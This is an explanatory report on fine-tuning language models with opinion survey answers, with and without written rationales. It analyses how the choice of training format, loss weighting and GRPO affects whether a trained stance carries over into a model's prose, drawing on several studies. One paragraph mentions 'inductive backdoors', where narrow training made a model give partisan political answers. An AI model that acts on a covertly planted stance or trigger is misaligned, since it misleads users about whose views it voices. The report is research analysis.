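# Adding written rationales to opinion fine-tuning data

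## What a written rationale adds to a survey answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, express opinions when people ask them about welfare, abortion or guns. Researchers can shift those opinions with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the answers they want. Opinion polls provide many such examples, with questions carefully worded by experts and answers from thousands of people. But polls rarely record the reasons for those answers, so a model trained on them learns only from the options people chose. Some researchers therefore add a rationale to each answer, a few sentences that explain or defend it, and train the model on both. Adding rationales might make the model's essays express the trained opinion, or it might just teach the model to argue well.

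*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) uses an example question from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation: should the US government give people in need more assistance (A), less (B), or about as much as it does now (C)? If a researcher wants the model to answer A and has a two-sentence rationale for that answer (invented for this report), the same survey item can become four different training examples.

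| Format | Text the model learns to produce after the question |
|---|---|
| Letter only (bare-answer) | A |
| Answer, then reasons (answer-first) | A. Many people with jobs still cannot cover rent and food. Public help keeps them housed until their wages catch up. |
| Reasons, then answer (rationale-first) | Many people with jobs still cannot cover rent and food. Public help keeps them housed until their wages catch up. Answer: A |
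| Reasons only | Many people with jobs still cannot cover rent and food. Public help keeps them housed until their wages catch up. |

All four push a model towards the same stance, meaning the side it takes on a question, whether it picks a letter or writes prose. They differ in which words push it there, and understanding that difference requires a little background on how training works.

### Tokens, losses and rewards

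A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives each possible next token a probability. An option letter is normally one token, so researchers can read the model's opinion from the probabilities of the letters, without having it write a sentence. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this for nine models on 1,498 Pew questions. They set the refusal option aside and rescaled the other probabilities to sum to one. A model with 0.6 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.3 on C leans towards more assistance.

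Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to make each token of a target text more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 1.61 if it was 20%. For a longer target, standard training averages the loss over all tokens. When survey answers are letters, the target can also be the share of people who chose each option. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained the letter probabilities to match these shares among Pew respondents.

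During fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each token from the earlier tokens in the target text, not from its own output. So when the rationale comes first, the model learns to predict the final answer letter from a complete argument that someone else wrote.

Reinforcement learning on the answer doesn't require a reference rationale. The model writes its own reasoning and answer, and a program checks the answer against the survey. Language models usually receive a single reward for the entire response, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Zhang and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

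The opinion studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). As Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, the model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, if 4 of 16 answers end on the right letter, the average reward is 0.25, so those four score about +1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the four correct answers, including their reasoning, more likely and the tokens in the other twelve less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the reward has no effect on the update.

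### Which words carry the stance

Write x for the question, y for the answer and r for the rationale. The total losses under SFT, before any averaging, are:

- Letter only: −log p(y|x)
- Answer-first: −log p(y|x) − log p(r|x,y)
- Rationale-first: −log p(r|x) − log p(y|x,r)
- Reasons only: −log p(r|x)

The bar means "given", so p(r|x,y) is the probability of the rationale for a model that already has the question and the answer. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, train vision-language models on both orders of answer and rationale at once. They use the same rationale in each, so only the order differs.

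In the answer-first loss, the first term is the letter-only loss, so the model learns to choose without seeing any reasons. It then learns to write reasons given the choice, and it can get good at that without changing its stance, by learning to defend A whenever the answer is A. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a study of video generation, notes that in its own answer-first targets the explanation comes after a fixed decision and cannot inform it, so it serves as extra text to learn from. Training on the reasons may still shift the model's choices, because both terms update the same weights.

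In rationale-first data the model has to predict the argument from the question alone. Suppose that before training it gives option A a probability of only 20%. In the letter-only and answer-first formats the letter then has a loss of 1.61. In the rationale-first format, the model reaches the letter after two sentences in favour of public help, and it might give A a probability of 98%, for a loss of 0.02. The missing 1.59 has moved into the rationale. For a model whose probabilities agree across the two orders, Bayes' rule makes this exact:

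−log p(r|x) = −log p(r|x,y) − log p(y|x) + log p(y|x,r)

The loss on a rationale when the answer is not given equals the loss on the same rationale when the answer is given, plus 1.61, minus 0.02. Training therefore pushes the model to change sides almost entirely through the words of the rationale, mostly the first ones that reveal which side it supports.

Liang and colleagues gave two models the human-written rationales from a set of questions about pictures, and both then answered almost perfectly. This shows how little information the answer letter can add to a rationale. Those questions have correct answers, though, and the letter would add more to an opinion rationale that concedes a lot to the other side. Where the rationale is one-sided, training on the reasons alone drops a loss term that was already close to zero, and the model mainly misses practice at turning an argument into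 a letter.

### The answer's share of the loss

The rationale's length matters as well as its order, because a longer rationale makes the answer a smaller share of the loss terms. If the answer is one token, the rationale is 80 tokens, and each token has equal weight, the answer supplies 1 of 81 loss terms, or about 1.2%.

Real training data are often more lopsided than that. In the Columbia University study by Zhang and colleagues, synthetic rationales, written by a language model, often run to 100–200 tokens, so a one-token answer would make up 0.5–1% of the terms. The rationales they call human-written run to 20–40 tokens, which would make the answer's share 2.4–4.8%. Li, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, counted 25 formatting tokens and 135 rationale tokens for every answer token in a set of mathematics problems. They warn that the model then concentrates on the rationale and learns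 too little of the answer. Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Thinking*, cite a dataset whose reasoning is on average 150 times as long as its responses.

The remedy is to weight the parts separately. If the answer token has weight w and each of the 80 rationale tokens has weight 1, the answer's share is w/(w + 80). Jo, in a separate experiment with short written answers, tried weights of 5, 10 and 20 on the first token. *Omne-R1* (2025) goes at it from the other end and cuts the weight of reasoning tokens to 0.1. Perek and colleagues average the loss within each part first, so that length drops out altogether:

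L = w_r · (mean loss over rationale tokens) + w_a · (mean loss over answer tokens)

They hold the answer weight w_a at 1 and lower the rationale weight w_r from 1 to 0.5 as training goes on. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) likewise gives the reasoning, the final safety label and the explanation an averaged loss each. For the 80-token example, the schemes work out like this:

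| Weighting | Answer's share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Every token equal | 1.2% |
| Answer token at 5 | 5.9% |
| Rationale tokens at 0.1 | 11.1% |
| Answer token at 20 | 20% |
| Separate averages, equal weights | 50% |
| Separate averages, rationale weight halved | 66.7% |

These percentages count terms, so they are only a rough guide to how much the model learns from each part. Many tokens in a rationale are grammar that a good model already predicts, and they contribute almost nothing. Extra weight on the letter strengthens the choice itself in answer-first data, but in rationale-first data it strengthens the step from a finished argument to its letter, which was already easy, and the stance stays mostly in the prose.

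### Where the reasons come from

Some rationales come from the people who hold the view. German parties, for example, write a comment explaining each of their positions in the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that matches voters with parties. Such comments are scarce. Berdoz and colleagues at ETH Zurich point out that survey data contain final stances but no reasoning, so most studies have to get their rationales elsewhere.

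The usual substitute is a synthetic rationale. Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini to reason to an answer. They kept the reasoning if the answer matched the survey, and otherwise gave the model the survey's answer and asked it to justify it. For survey questions, they asked the model why an option is the most popular in a demographic group. Explaining why liberals want more assistance is not quite the same as arguing for it. Berdoz and colleagues had a larger model write arguments for and against each policy.

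Writing rationales to fit known answers creates a mismatch between training and use. Su, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for models that predict dementia from health records in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*. In rationale-first training, the model learns to predict after an explanation whose writer knew the outcome, but in use it predicts after an explanation it generates itself, which may be wrong.

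The dementia results are reported as ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a future patient above a person who stays healthy, where 0.5 is guessing. One model scored 0.782 after label-only training, 0.738 after rationale-first training, and 0.814 when the same rationales came after the label. A second model showed the same pattern (0.771, 0.676 and 0.788). A clinical expert had rated the rationales highly, so medical errors in them are unlikely to explain the lower rationale-first scores. *Diffusion-DRF*, however, found no evidence that order mattered for its video models. Neither task is much like giving an opinion. Unlike a survey question, a health record constrains which answer is right, so the size of the dementia effect is a poor guide to what would happen with stances.

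Under reinforcement learning, the model supplies the reasons itself. Nobody vouches for them, and a weak argument that reaches the correct answer letter gets the same reward as a good one. The reasons also start out in the model's existing wording. Reinforcement learning is easy to combine with training on written rationales. In one of their set-ups, Berdoz and colleagues train on synthetic arguments first and then switch to GRPO.

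### Choices, justifications and free writing

A study can look for the effect of adding rationales in several places, most commonly in the model's choices on questions that the researchers kept out of training. This test is the easiest to run and the closest to the training data.

Zhang and colleagues also evaluated the quality of the justifications. They showed a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the question and the rationale, but not the perspective that the first model had to adopt, and asked which answer the rationale supported. Rationale-answer consistency is how often the second model picks the answer that the first model gave. Because it measures only whether the rationale and answer fit together, a model that argues clearly for the wrong answer and then picks it gets a full score.

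A model's stance in free writing has to be measured separately because it may differ from the model's multiple-choice answers. For *Framing the Narrative* (2026), researchers had models respond to political prompts in at most 50 words, without asking for the models' own opinions. Three other models, which were not told who had written each response, scored it on the same five-point scale as the multiple-choice items, and the median became the stance score. The responses are shorter than an essay, but the shared scale lets researchers compare them with the multiple-choice answers. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, models systematically express different values in forced-choice formats than in open ones, and findings conflict on the direction of the change.

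### What the reasons might do

One expectation is that training on rationales will lead a model to express the trained stance in prose as well as in survey answers. Su and colleagues' intuition is that a model should generalize better if it learns why an answer is right as well as what the answer is. For opinions, there is also a more mechanical argument. A rationale is already a small piece of persuasive writing, and in the rationale-first format the model has to learn the stance through the rationale's wording, so writing an essay is close to what it practised. If this is right, a model trained with rationales should take the trained side in essays on held-out questions more often than one trained on the same answers without them. This would be stance transfer, where a trained stance appears in a kind of output that was not part of training.

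Another expectation is that rationales teach argumentative style and little else. The model would learn to give reasons, make concessions and sound firm, whichever side it argues. Perek and colleagues describe a similar effect in models that reason about images. When long reasoning dominates the loss, these models become fluent in style but imprecise about facts. In opinion fine-tuning, the model would write better justifications and more polished essays, but its choices would stay the same and its essays would still argue for the old side.

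Alternatively, the rationale may help only because it is extra training text. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate conversations and found that even replacing the explanations with some kinds of random words worked better than training on the ratings alone. If this explanation is right, rationales would improve choices on held-out items, part of that gain would remain even if the reasons were nonsense, and the model's essays would change no more than they would after training on answers alone.

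Evidence is mixed on how much training on bare answers changes a model's free writing. Jo saw no discernible change in free-form answers after letter-only training. But *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) reports that training on discrete answers to cultural questions carried over to open-ended answers, with relative gains in consistency of 13% to 31% across the multiple-choice and open-ended tests.

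## What training on bare survey answers changes

If training on bare answers alone can change a model's essays, an essay that argues for the trained side is no evidence that rationales caused the model to take that side. Several teams have trained models on multiple-choice letters, ratings or short answers, and a few of them looked at what the models wrote afterwards.

### Matching the shares in a poll

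Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B Instruct on 70% of the 1,506 Pew questions in OpinionQA and tested it on another 15%. Jo measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's, which depends on how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to make the two match. The untrained model's distance averaged 0.22 over the whole dataset. After training, it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions, so nearly all of the improvement carried over to questions the model had not seen.

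Some of that improvement may have little to do with opinions. On one Pew question about education spending, 53.8% of people called an increase a top priority and 34.0% called it important but not a top priority. A model that puts 95% on the first option can get closer to the public just by spreading its probability more evenly. Jo tested this by rescaling the untrained model's scores with a single number, the temperature, which can make every answer less certain but can't change which option ranks first. The average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.17, more than half the reduction that training achieved on the test questions.

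In a separate experiment, Jo sorted Pew questions into eight topics, trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. The model moved closer to public opinion in all but one of the pairings. The largest gains came from training on COVID and testing on trust in institutions, training on politics and testing on trust, and training on technology companies and testing on the culture around technology. Jo concludes that opinions on these topics are related and that the model uses this relationship.

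A general loss of certainty would also bring gains on every topic, and the trained model shows signs of one. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test where each question has one right answer, it was less certain and less accurate in almost all of the 15 subjects Jo plotted. Jo suspects that training on answer letters confused the model about letters in general. But lower certainty doesn't explain well why some pairs of topics gained so much more than others, so the model probably learned something about opinions too.

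Jo's finding that free-form answers did not discernibly change is based on an informal check. Jo gave the model eight prompts before and after training, collected 100 replies to each, and read them for general trends. Only two prompts were political, one about the death penalty and one about universal healthcare. The others included requests for a joke and for the capital of France. Nobody scored the stance of the replies, and a reader could easily miss a change from 50 to 60 favourable replies in 100.

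The training targets also make a change hard to see. Jo trained the model to reproduce the public's split, so even perfect transfer would produce a mixture of essays for and against, which might look much like the mixture before training. The model also had only one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The result is weak evidence that training on answer letters does not change the views a model expresses in prose, and it leaves open what happens when a larger model learns to favour one side.

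Jo did see changes in writing after training the same model on short written answers from *Family Feud*, a game show based on surveys of 100 people. For example, when asked to name something people read besides books, 49 of the 100 said magazines. After this training, the model wrote shorter replies, broke off about one in three of its short stories, and told the set-up of a joke without the punchline. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the difference from the Pew training, which used roughly 1,050 questions compared with 870 from *Family Feud*.

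Jo's explanation is that the model learned to stop early, because the *Family Feud* targets included the marker that ends a reply, while the Pew targets were only the answer letter. So the form of the writing changed. Because the *Family Feud* questions weren't about opinions, the experiment can't show whether a stance learned from short written answers also appears in prose.

Letter-only training sometimes includes the end marker. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes training four models of up to four billion parameters on three large surveys, using up to 4.7 million answers from one of them. The training target was the letter followed by the end marker, which might well shorten a model's essays, judging by Jo's result. The researchers measured the outcome on the option letters.

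### From ratings to moral verdicts

Training on answers without reasons can still change how a model judges situations that look nothing like a survey. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) started from ten basic human values described by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, achievement and conformity. They prepared 594 statements that each express one value, such as that the autonomy to question information is essential for personal growth. They prompted the model to rate each statement from 1 to 6, giving only a number and no reasons. They combined the statements with differently worded instructions to produce 16,000 examples.

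To train a model against one of ten values, researchers set the rating of every statement about that value to 1 and kept the model's usual ratings for the other nine. They did this for each value with Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They also trained a control version of each model on the same prompts with its usual ratings, so any difference comes from the changed ratings and not from practice at giving numbers. On held-out statements about the target value, ratings fell by an average of 2.26 points for Falcon3, 2.39 for Llama and 2.57 for Qwen3. Ratings for the other values moved by 0.18 to 0.56 points.

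The researchers then used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A reader who cares a lot about security would probably side with the poster, while one who cares less might blame them. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdicts that readers with high and low commitment to it would favour. Two people checked 290 of these labels and gave them average scores of 4.10 out of 5 for the choice of value and 4.38 for the verdicts.

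The model could choose between three verdicts: in the wrong, not in the wrong, or neutral. Nie and colleagues compared the probabilities in the trained model and the control, and combined the changes into one number, the probability gain:

gain = (change in the low-commitment verdict) − (change in the high-commitment verdict) + ½ · (change in the remaining verdict)

Suppose training against the value of security moves 10 percentage points from "not in the wrong" to "in the wrong" in the loan example. The gain is 20%, because the formula counts both the drop in one verdict and the rise in the other. Across 2,838 posts about the seven values that came up often enough, the average gains were 5.08% for Falcon3, 10.58% for Llama and 18.50% for Qwen3. Qwen3's gain is equivalent to about nine percentage points moving directly from one verdict to its opposite. That is a real shift in how the model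 judges people, but usually not enough to reverse a confident verdict.

The averages combine very different results for individual values. Qwen3 gained 60.66% on security, while training against power had a statistically significant effect only in Llama. Training against conformity lowered all three models' ratings of conformity statements by 1.88 to 3.13 points, as intended, but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction.

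Nie and colleagues suspected the wording of the statements. About three quarters of the conformity statements contained words of restraint such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", and only a fifth contained words of action such as "choose" or "pursue". They had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements in more active language while keeping the value the same, and rewrite statements about three other values in less active language. The table gives the probability gain in percent before and after rewriting for conformity and two of the other values.

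| Value | Rewritten from | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | restraint to action | −3.58 → 3.55 | −2.39 → 2.81 | −3.04 → 2.03 |
| Benevolence | action to restraint | 3.48 → −0.57 | 9.04 → 1.32 | 13.98 → 10.36 |
| Universalism | action to restraint | 3.62 → −0.22 | 8.17 → 2.16 | 14.55 → −11.76 |

Self-direction, the remaining value, also transferred less after the rewriting in every model. The models learned to give a rating of 1 throughout, and only the statements changed. Bare-answer training therefore still depends on language, because the model reads the question before it answers, and the question's wording affects what the model learns from the answer. A fair test of rationales has to use identical questions with and without them. Rationales might also help most where a question is phrased as restraint, by supplying the active language it lacks,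 though Nie and colleagues did not test this.

The researchers also tried one kind of training on written text, direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one text over another. Each pair contained a statement for a value and a statement against it. The average gains were 1.13% for Falcon3, −3.59% for Llama and 0.29% for Qwen3, all well below the gains from bare ratings. DPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in more than its data, so this isn't a clean comparison of training on text with training on ratings. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that statements about values always teach a model more than numerical ratings do.

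Nie and colleagues tested the models on the Reddit posts by computing the probability of each of the three verdict labels, so the models wrote nothing about the posts. They also ran some of the models through MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games in which the model picks a numbered action at each step. Training against achievement lowered the game scores of all three models, and training against power had mixed effects. Both tests show that the effects of training on ratings can carry over to new situations, but in both the model picks from a list. They don't show whether the model would also defend its new verdicts in an essay. Nie and colleagues name open-ended advice, dialogue and long-form writing as future work.

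### Asking a model to explain its rating

Researchers can get prose from a model that gives ratings by asking it to explain them. Terry (2026) did this in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, after fine-tuning copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on examples that all asked for the model's favourite sports team. One copy learned 98 answers naming teams from coastal US states, and another learned 99 answers naming teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative.

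Terry then asked nine political questions, on subjects such as gay marriage, immigration and the two main US parties, and had the models answer with a digit from 0 to 9. The untrained model put over 95% of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine. Both trained copies spread their answers over more digits, sometimes centred several points from the original answer. But the two copies changed in similar ways and in no clear partisan direction. Both, for example, became more supportive of gun rights and abortion. Terry suggests that they may simply have learned to express opinions, since the untrained model tends to deny having any.

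To collect explanations, Terry selected ratings that were extreme by the untrained model's standards and placed each one in the conversation as the trained model's own answer. Terry then asked the trained model to elaborate, 50 times per rating. The untrained Qwen model sorted the responses into justifications, reversals, contradictions, non-answers and incoherent text.

The southern copy gave conflicting explanations for rating gay marriage 1 out of 9. In one, it wrote that it chose 1 to show that it did not support gay marriage. In another, it wrote that the answer should have been a 9, and in a third it contradicted the rating by calling marriage equality a basic human right. The coastal copy produced more incoherent text when explaining these extreme ratings, and it justified them less often, even excluding the incoherent cases. When asked about its own usual ratings, the untrained model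 almost always justified them.

Terry chose the ratings for being extreme, and the trained copies gave such ratings only occasionally. A model that had to defend a 1 may have put most of its probability on higher digits, in which case its prose was closer to its usual view than the rating was. The reversals therefore don't necessarily show that the number reflects a new stance and the prose an old one.

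The trained copies also gave a mixture of justifications, reversals and contradictions when Terry asked about ratings that matched the untrained model's usual answer, even though they had no old stance to go back to. So the training seems to have damaged the models' ability to explain any rating. This is consistent with Jo's *Family Feud* model, which also wrote worse after training on answers of a few words. This damage makes the elaborations poor evidence for or against stance transfer.

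Training a model on short answers to narrow questions can move its political answers in a clear direction if the training answers have an obvious common theme. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish, and it then gave partisan pro-Israel responses to political questions. Terry's two copies may have ended up so alike because a list of southern football and baseball teams suggests a political party much less clearly than a list of Israeli dishes suggests a country.

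### Scoring the prose

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested prose much more strictly than Jo did. They studied what they call default collapse, in which a model's ordinary answers come to express one perspective and rarely any other. They trained models only on multiple-choice questions, then removed the options and scored what the models wrote.

Their main dataset, CDEval, contains 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each offers two actions that represent opposite ends of one of six cultural values. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible, which reflects how much a person wants to avoid uncertainty. The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end of each value, making twelve copies. They held out every question about work and family, along with a third of the questions on other subjects.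 That left 219 to 254 training questions per copy. Each copy was trained on them three times, with the options in both orders.

In multiple choice, the final Llama-3.1 copies chose the trained side on 100% of the held-out questions from familiar subjects and on 99% of those about work and about family.

For the free-form test, Dierking and colleagues prompted the model for its view in a few sentences. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated each reply from 1 to 7, where 1 and 7 are the two ends of the value and 4 is balanced. They told it to rate the position taken and ignore how long, hedged or well written the reply was, which helps keep argumentative style out of the score. They flipped the scale where necessary so that 7 always meant the trained side. Because they trained one copy towards each end, the untrained model's average is exactly 4.00.

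After training, the average was 6.09, about 70% of the distance from balanced to the end of the scale, although the models had seen no free-text answers in this training. Most of the movement came early, as the table shows. The table also includes two tests in which the researchers told the model which side to take.

| Llama-3.1, held-out questions | Untrained | After 48 updates | After 1,314 updates | End of training |
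|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with no instruction (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
| Prose when told to take the untrained side (7 = untrained side) | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |
| Multiple-choice questions on which the model follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

In the instructed tests, training changed the models' choices more thoroughly than their prose. After 1,314 updates, the models picked the trained option on almost every question, even when told to take the other side. When they had to write a few sentences instead, they still leaned towards the side they were told to take, with an average of 4.89. This is the opposite of the worry that rationales change a model's arguments but not its choices. It also means that multiple-choice results can overstate how far a model has adopted a stance.

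Dierking and colleagues found a similar shift in prose when they trained Llama-3.1 with rewards instead of target answers. A separate reward model scored the two options, and a setting called β controlled how far the trained model could depart from its original behaviour. The average stance in uninstructed prose was 4.42 at the tightest setting (β = 5), 5.50 at β = 50 and 6.16 at the loosest (β = 1,000). At the loosest setting, however, the judge accepted only 67% of the replies and discarded the rest as malformed, a label that covers repetition, refusals and replies that never address the question. Pushing harder for the trained stance may therefore strengthen it in prose but leave fewer usable replies.

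These results set a high baseline for rationales. If training on bare answers brings a model's prose to 6.09 out of 7, rationales can add at most 0.91. They might still reach that score with fewer questions, or work better on essay prompts that don't ask for the model's own view.

The training target may explain why the prose changed here but not, as far as Jo could tell, in the letter-only experiment. Dierking and colleagues trained on the full text of the chosen option rather than its letter. An option such as deferring to a leader's experience and judgment gives no argument, so this is still bare-answer training, but the model is trained to produce words that state a position.

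Another possible explanation is that Dierking and colleagues trained each copy of their model on questions that all pushed towards the same end of one value, while Jo's targets followed the public's divided opinions across many subjects. Nie and colleagues also used one-sided ratings, which affected verdicts on new situations even though each rating was a single digit. This suggests that one-sided targets matter for transfer between kinds of choice, but it doesn't show whether training on single letters or digits would be enough to change a model's prose. Dierking and colleagues also used a larger model than Jo and scored its replies. Jo read through the replies without scoring them, and so could have missed a modest change. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train the same model on the same one-sided questions, once with letters and once with option sentences, and score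 the essays from both.

CDEval's questions are also quite different from political opinion questions. GPT-4 wrote them, research students checked that the two options expressed distinct positions, and the topics include travel plans and disagreements with a team leader. Poll questions are messier, and chatbots often answer questions about politics more cautiously than questions about travel.

Dierking and colleagues repeated the training on Pew surveys, using 719 political questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposite majorities of more than 65%. They trained one copy of the model towards each group on 345 of the questions and tested both copies on the other 374. The untrained model took the liberal side on 82% of the test questions and the conservative side on 18%, which averages 50%. The trained copies took their own group's side on 93% on average.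 The average was 89% on a smaller set of religious questions that contrasted atheists with Protestants. For these surveys, they report the models' choices between option letters but no scores for prose.

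## Explanations added to survey answers in the Columbia comparison

Training on bare answers can change a model's choices and, in at least one experiment, its prose. A test of rationales should therefore measure how much they add when the answers stay the same. Zhang and colleagues at Columbia University did this with opinion data, training models on the same answers with and without reasons. They also tried reinforcement learning on the answer.

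The researchers wanted a "steerable" model, meaning one that can adopt any perspective a user names, rather than one with its own stance. Given a question s and a perspective d, the model should pick the answer a with the highest probability p(a | d, s). The same question about welfare therefore appears in the training data with one answer for liberals and another for conservatives.

### The two datasets

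Zhang and colleagues took their survey data from OpinionQA, the collection of Pew questions that Jo also used. They paired each of 1,498 questions with about 60 demographic groups and treated each group's most common answer as correct. They trained on 77,000 of these pairs and tested on 9,000, with no question in both sets.

Their other dataset, Value Kaleidoscope, contains 218,000 pairs, each matching a situation with a value, right or duty. One pair matches stealing food to feed orphans with the right to life and wellbeing. The model has to predict whether the value, right or duty supports the act, opposes it, or could do either. The training set has 174,000 pairs and the test set has 22,000.

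Each pair in Value Kaleidoscope comes with a short explanation written by a language model, though Zhang and colleagues call these explanations human-written. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), explain that people wrote only the situations. OpenAI's GPT-4 then listed the relevant values, rights and duties, explained each one, and decided whether it supported or opposed the act. Three people checked each item in a tenth of the data. All three approved 91% of the values, rights and duties, and all three agreed with 87% of the support-or-oppose labels.

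The comparison between "human-written" and synthetic reasons is therefore between two sets of synthetic reasons, which differ in length and in which model wrote them. GPT-4 was also explaining its own label, while the other model sometimes had to justify an answer it had not chosen.

### Four kinds of training

Zhang and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. For all supervised training, they started from the base versions, which have not been trained as assistants, and updated every weight in a single pass through the data. For each model, they changed only the target text.

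In answer-only training, the model learned to produce the answer directly after the question and perspective. When trained on the "human-written" reasons, it learned to produce the dataset's explanation and then the answer. OpinionQA has no explanations, so the "human-written" version exists only for Value Kaleidoscope.

GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the synthetic reasons in up to two attempts. Suppose most conservatives want less government assistance. If the model reached that answer on its own, Zhang and colleagues kept its first attempt. If it chose "about the right amount", they gave it the survey's answer and asked for a new explanation. The second prompt told it to arrive at the conclusion naturally at the end, without giving it away at the beginning. The resulting text therefore reads as if the reasoning led to the answer, even though the model was given the answer first.

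Rewriting was probably common. The larger GPT-4.1, asked to reason without any training, matched the correct answer on only 66.3% of the OpinionQA test items and 76.5% of those from Value Kaleidoscope. If GPT-4.1 Mini did no better, at least a third of the OpinionQA rationales and almost a quarter of the others were written to fit the correct answer. A model has the most to learn from these items, because its first guess about the group is likely to be wrong. *Choose Your Lens* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that models often invent convenient facts when they have to justify a requested stance, so the rationales for these items may be the least reliable.

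Zhang and colleagues used GRPO for reinforcement learning, with the model writing 16 attempts at each item. Llama again started from its base version, but Qwen started from its Instruct version, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The Qwen results therefore mix the effects of reinforcement learning and a better starting point, so Llama gives the cleaner comparison.

### Choices on held-out items

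The table gives accuracy in percent, with balanced accuracy in brackets. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies for each possible answer, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

| Training | Value Kaleidoscope, Llama | Value Kaleidoscope, Qwen | OpinionQA, Llama | OpinionQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but asked to reason | 62.4 (55.2) | 65.5 (60.0) | 53.5 (38.5) | 55.7 (44.7) |
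| Answer only | 77.1 (66.2) | 78.8 (67.8) | 67.7 (67.5) | 69.4 (60.5) |
| "Human-written" reasons, then answer | 78.7 (68.3) | 79.4 (69.7) | – | – |
| Synthetic reasons, then answer | 76.9 (67.6) | 76.1 (68.1) | 65.8 (64.2) | 66.1 (65.6) |
| Reinforcement learning on the answer | 81.1 (71.6) | 81.3 (71.9) | 72.3 (74.5) | 70.2 (74.4) |

Most of the improvement came from training on the answers. On OpinionQA, answer-only training raised Llama's accuracy by 14.2 points over the untrained model, and reinforcement learning raised it by 18.8. Training with synthetic reasons produced less accurate choices than answer-only training in all four columns, although the gap for Llama on Value Kaleidoscope is only 0.2 points and could easily be due to chance.

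The OpinionQA gaps are less certain than a test set of 9,000 items suggests. Each question appears with about 60 groups, so the items come from only about 150 questions, and a model that misreads one question can get dozens of items wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested their gains for significance with McNemar's test, which treats every item as independent. Reinforcement learning's 4.6-point lead over answer-only training for Llama is probably large enough to remain significant under a stricter test, but its 0.8-point lead for Qwen may not be.

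Balanced accuracy changes the ranking. By this measure, synthetic reasons beat bare answers for both models on Value Kaleidoscope and for Qwen on OpinionQA. Zhang and colleagues also scored the Value Kaleidoscope items separately after leaving out those whose correct answer was "either", and from these scores it is possible to work out how the models did on the "either" items alone:

accuracy on "either" = 3 × (balanced accuracy on all items) − 2 × (balanced accuracy without "either")

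For Llama, this gives about 26% after answer-only training, 30% with the "human-written" reasons, 33% with synthetic reasons and 37% after reinforcement learning. Qwen rose from about 28% after answer-only training to about 38% with synthetic reasons. But synthetic reasons lowered accuracy on the clear cases, from 86.6% to 85.2% for Llama and from 88.3% to 83.2% for Qwen. Overall accuracy fell because only 15.9% of the items are "either" items.

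The rationales changed the models' choices by making them more likely to answer that a value could support either side. That may be useful for moral dilemmas, but it would weaken the stance in opinion training meant to instil one side. The OpinionQA figures don't show whether this tendency carried over, because "either" isn't a standard option there. The balanced scores probably treat the answer letters as the categories, and a letter stands for something different in each question.

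### Whether the reasons fit the answers

Zhang and colleagues measured rationale-answer consistency only for Llama and the untrained GPT-4.1, using 1,000 test items from each dataset and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reader.

| Model | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 96.2% | 95.7% |
| Llama, untrained | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama, "human-written" reasons | 82.2% | – |
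| Llama, synthetic reasons | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 70.3% |

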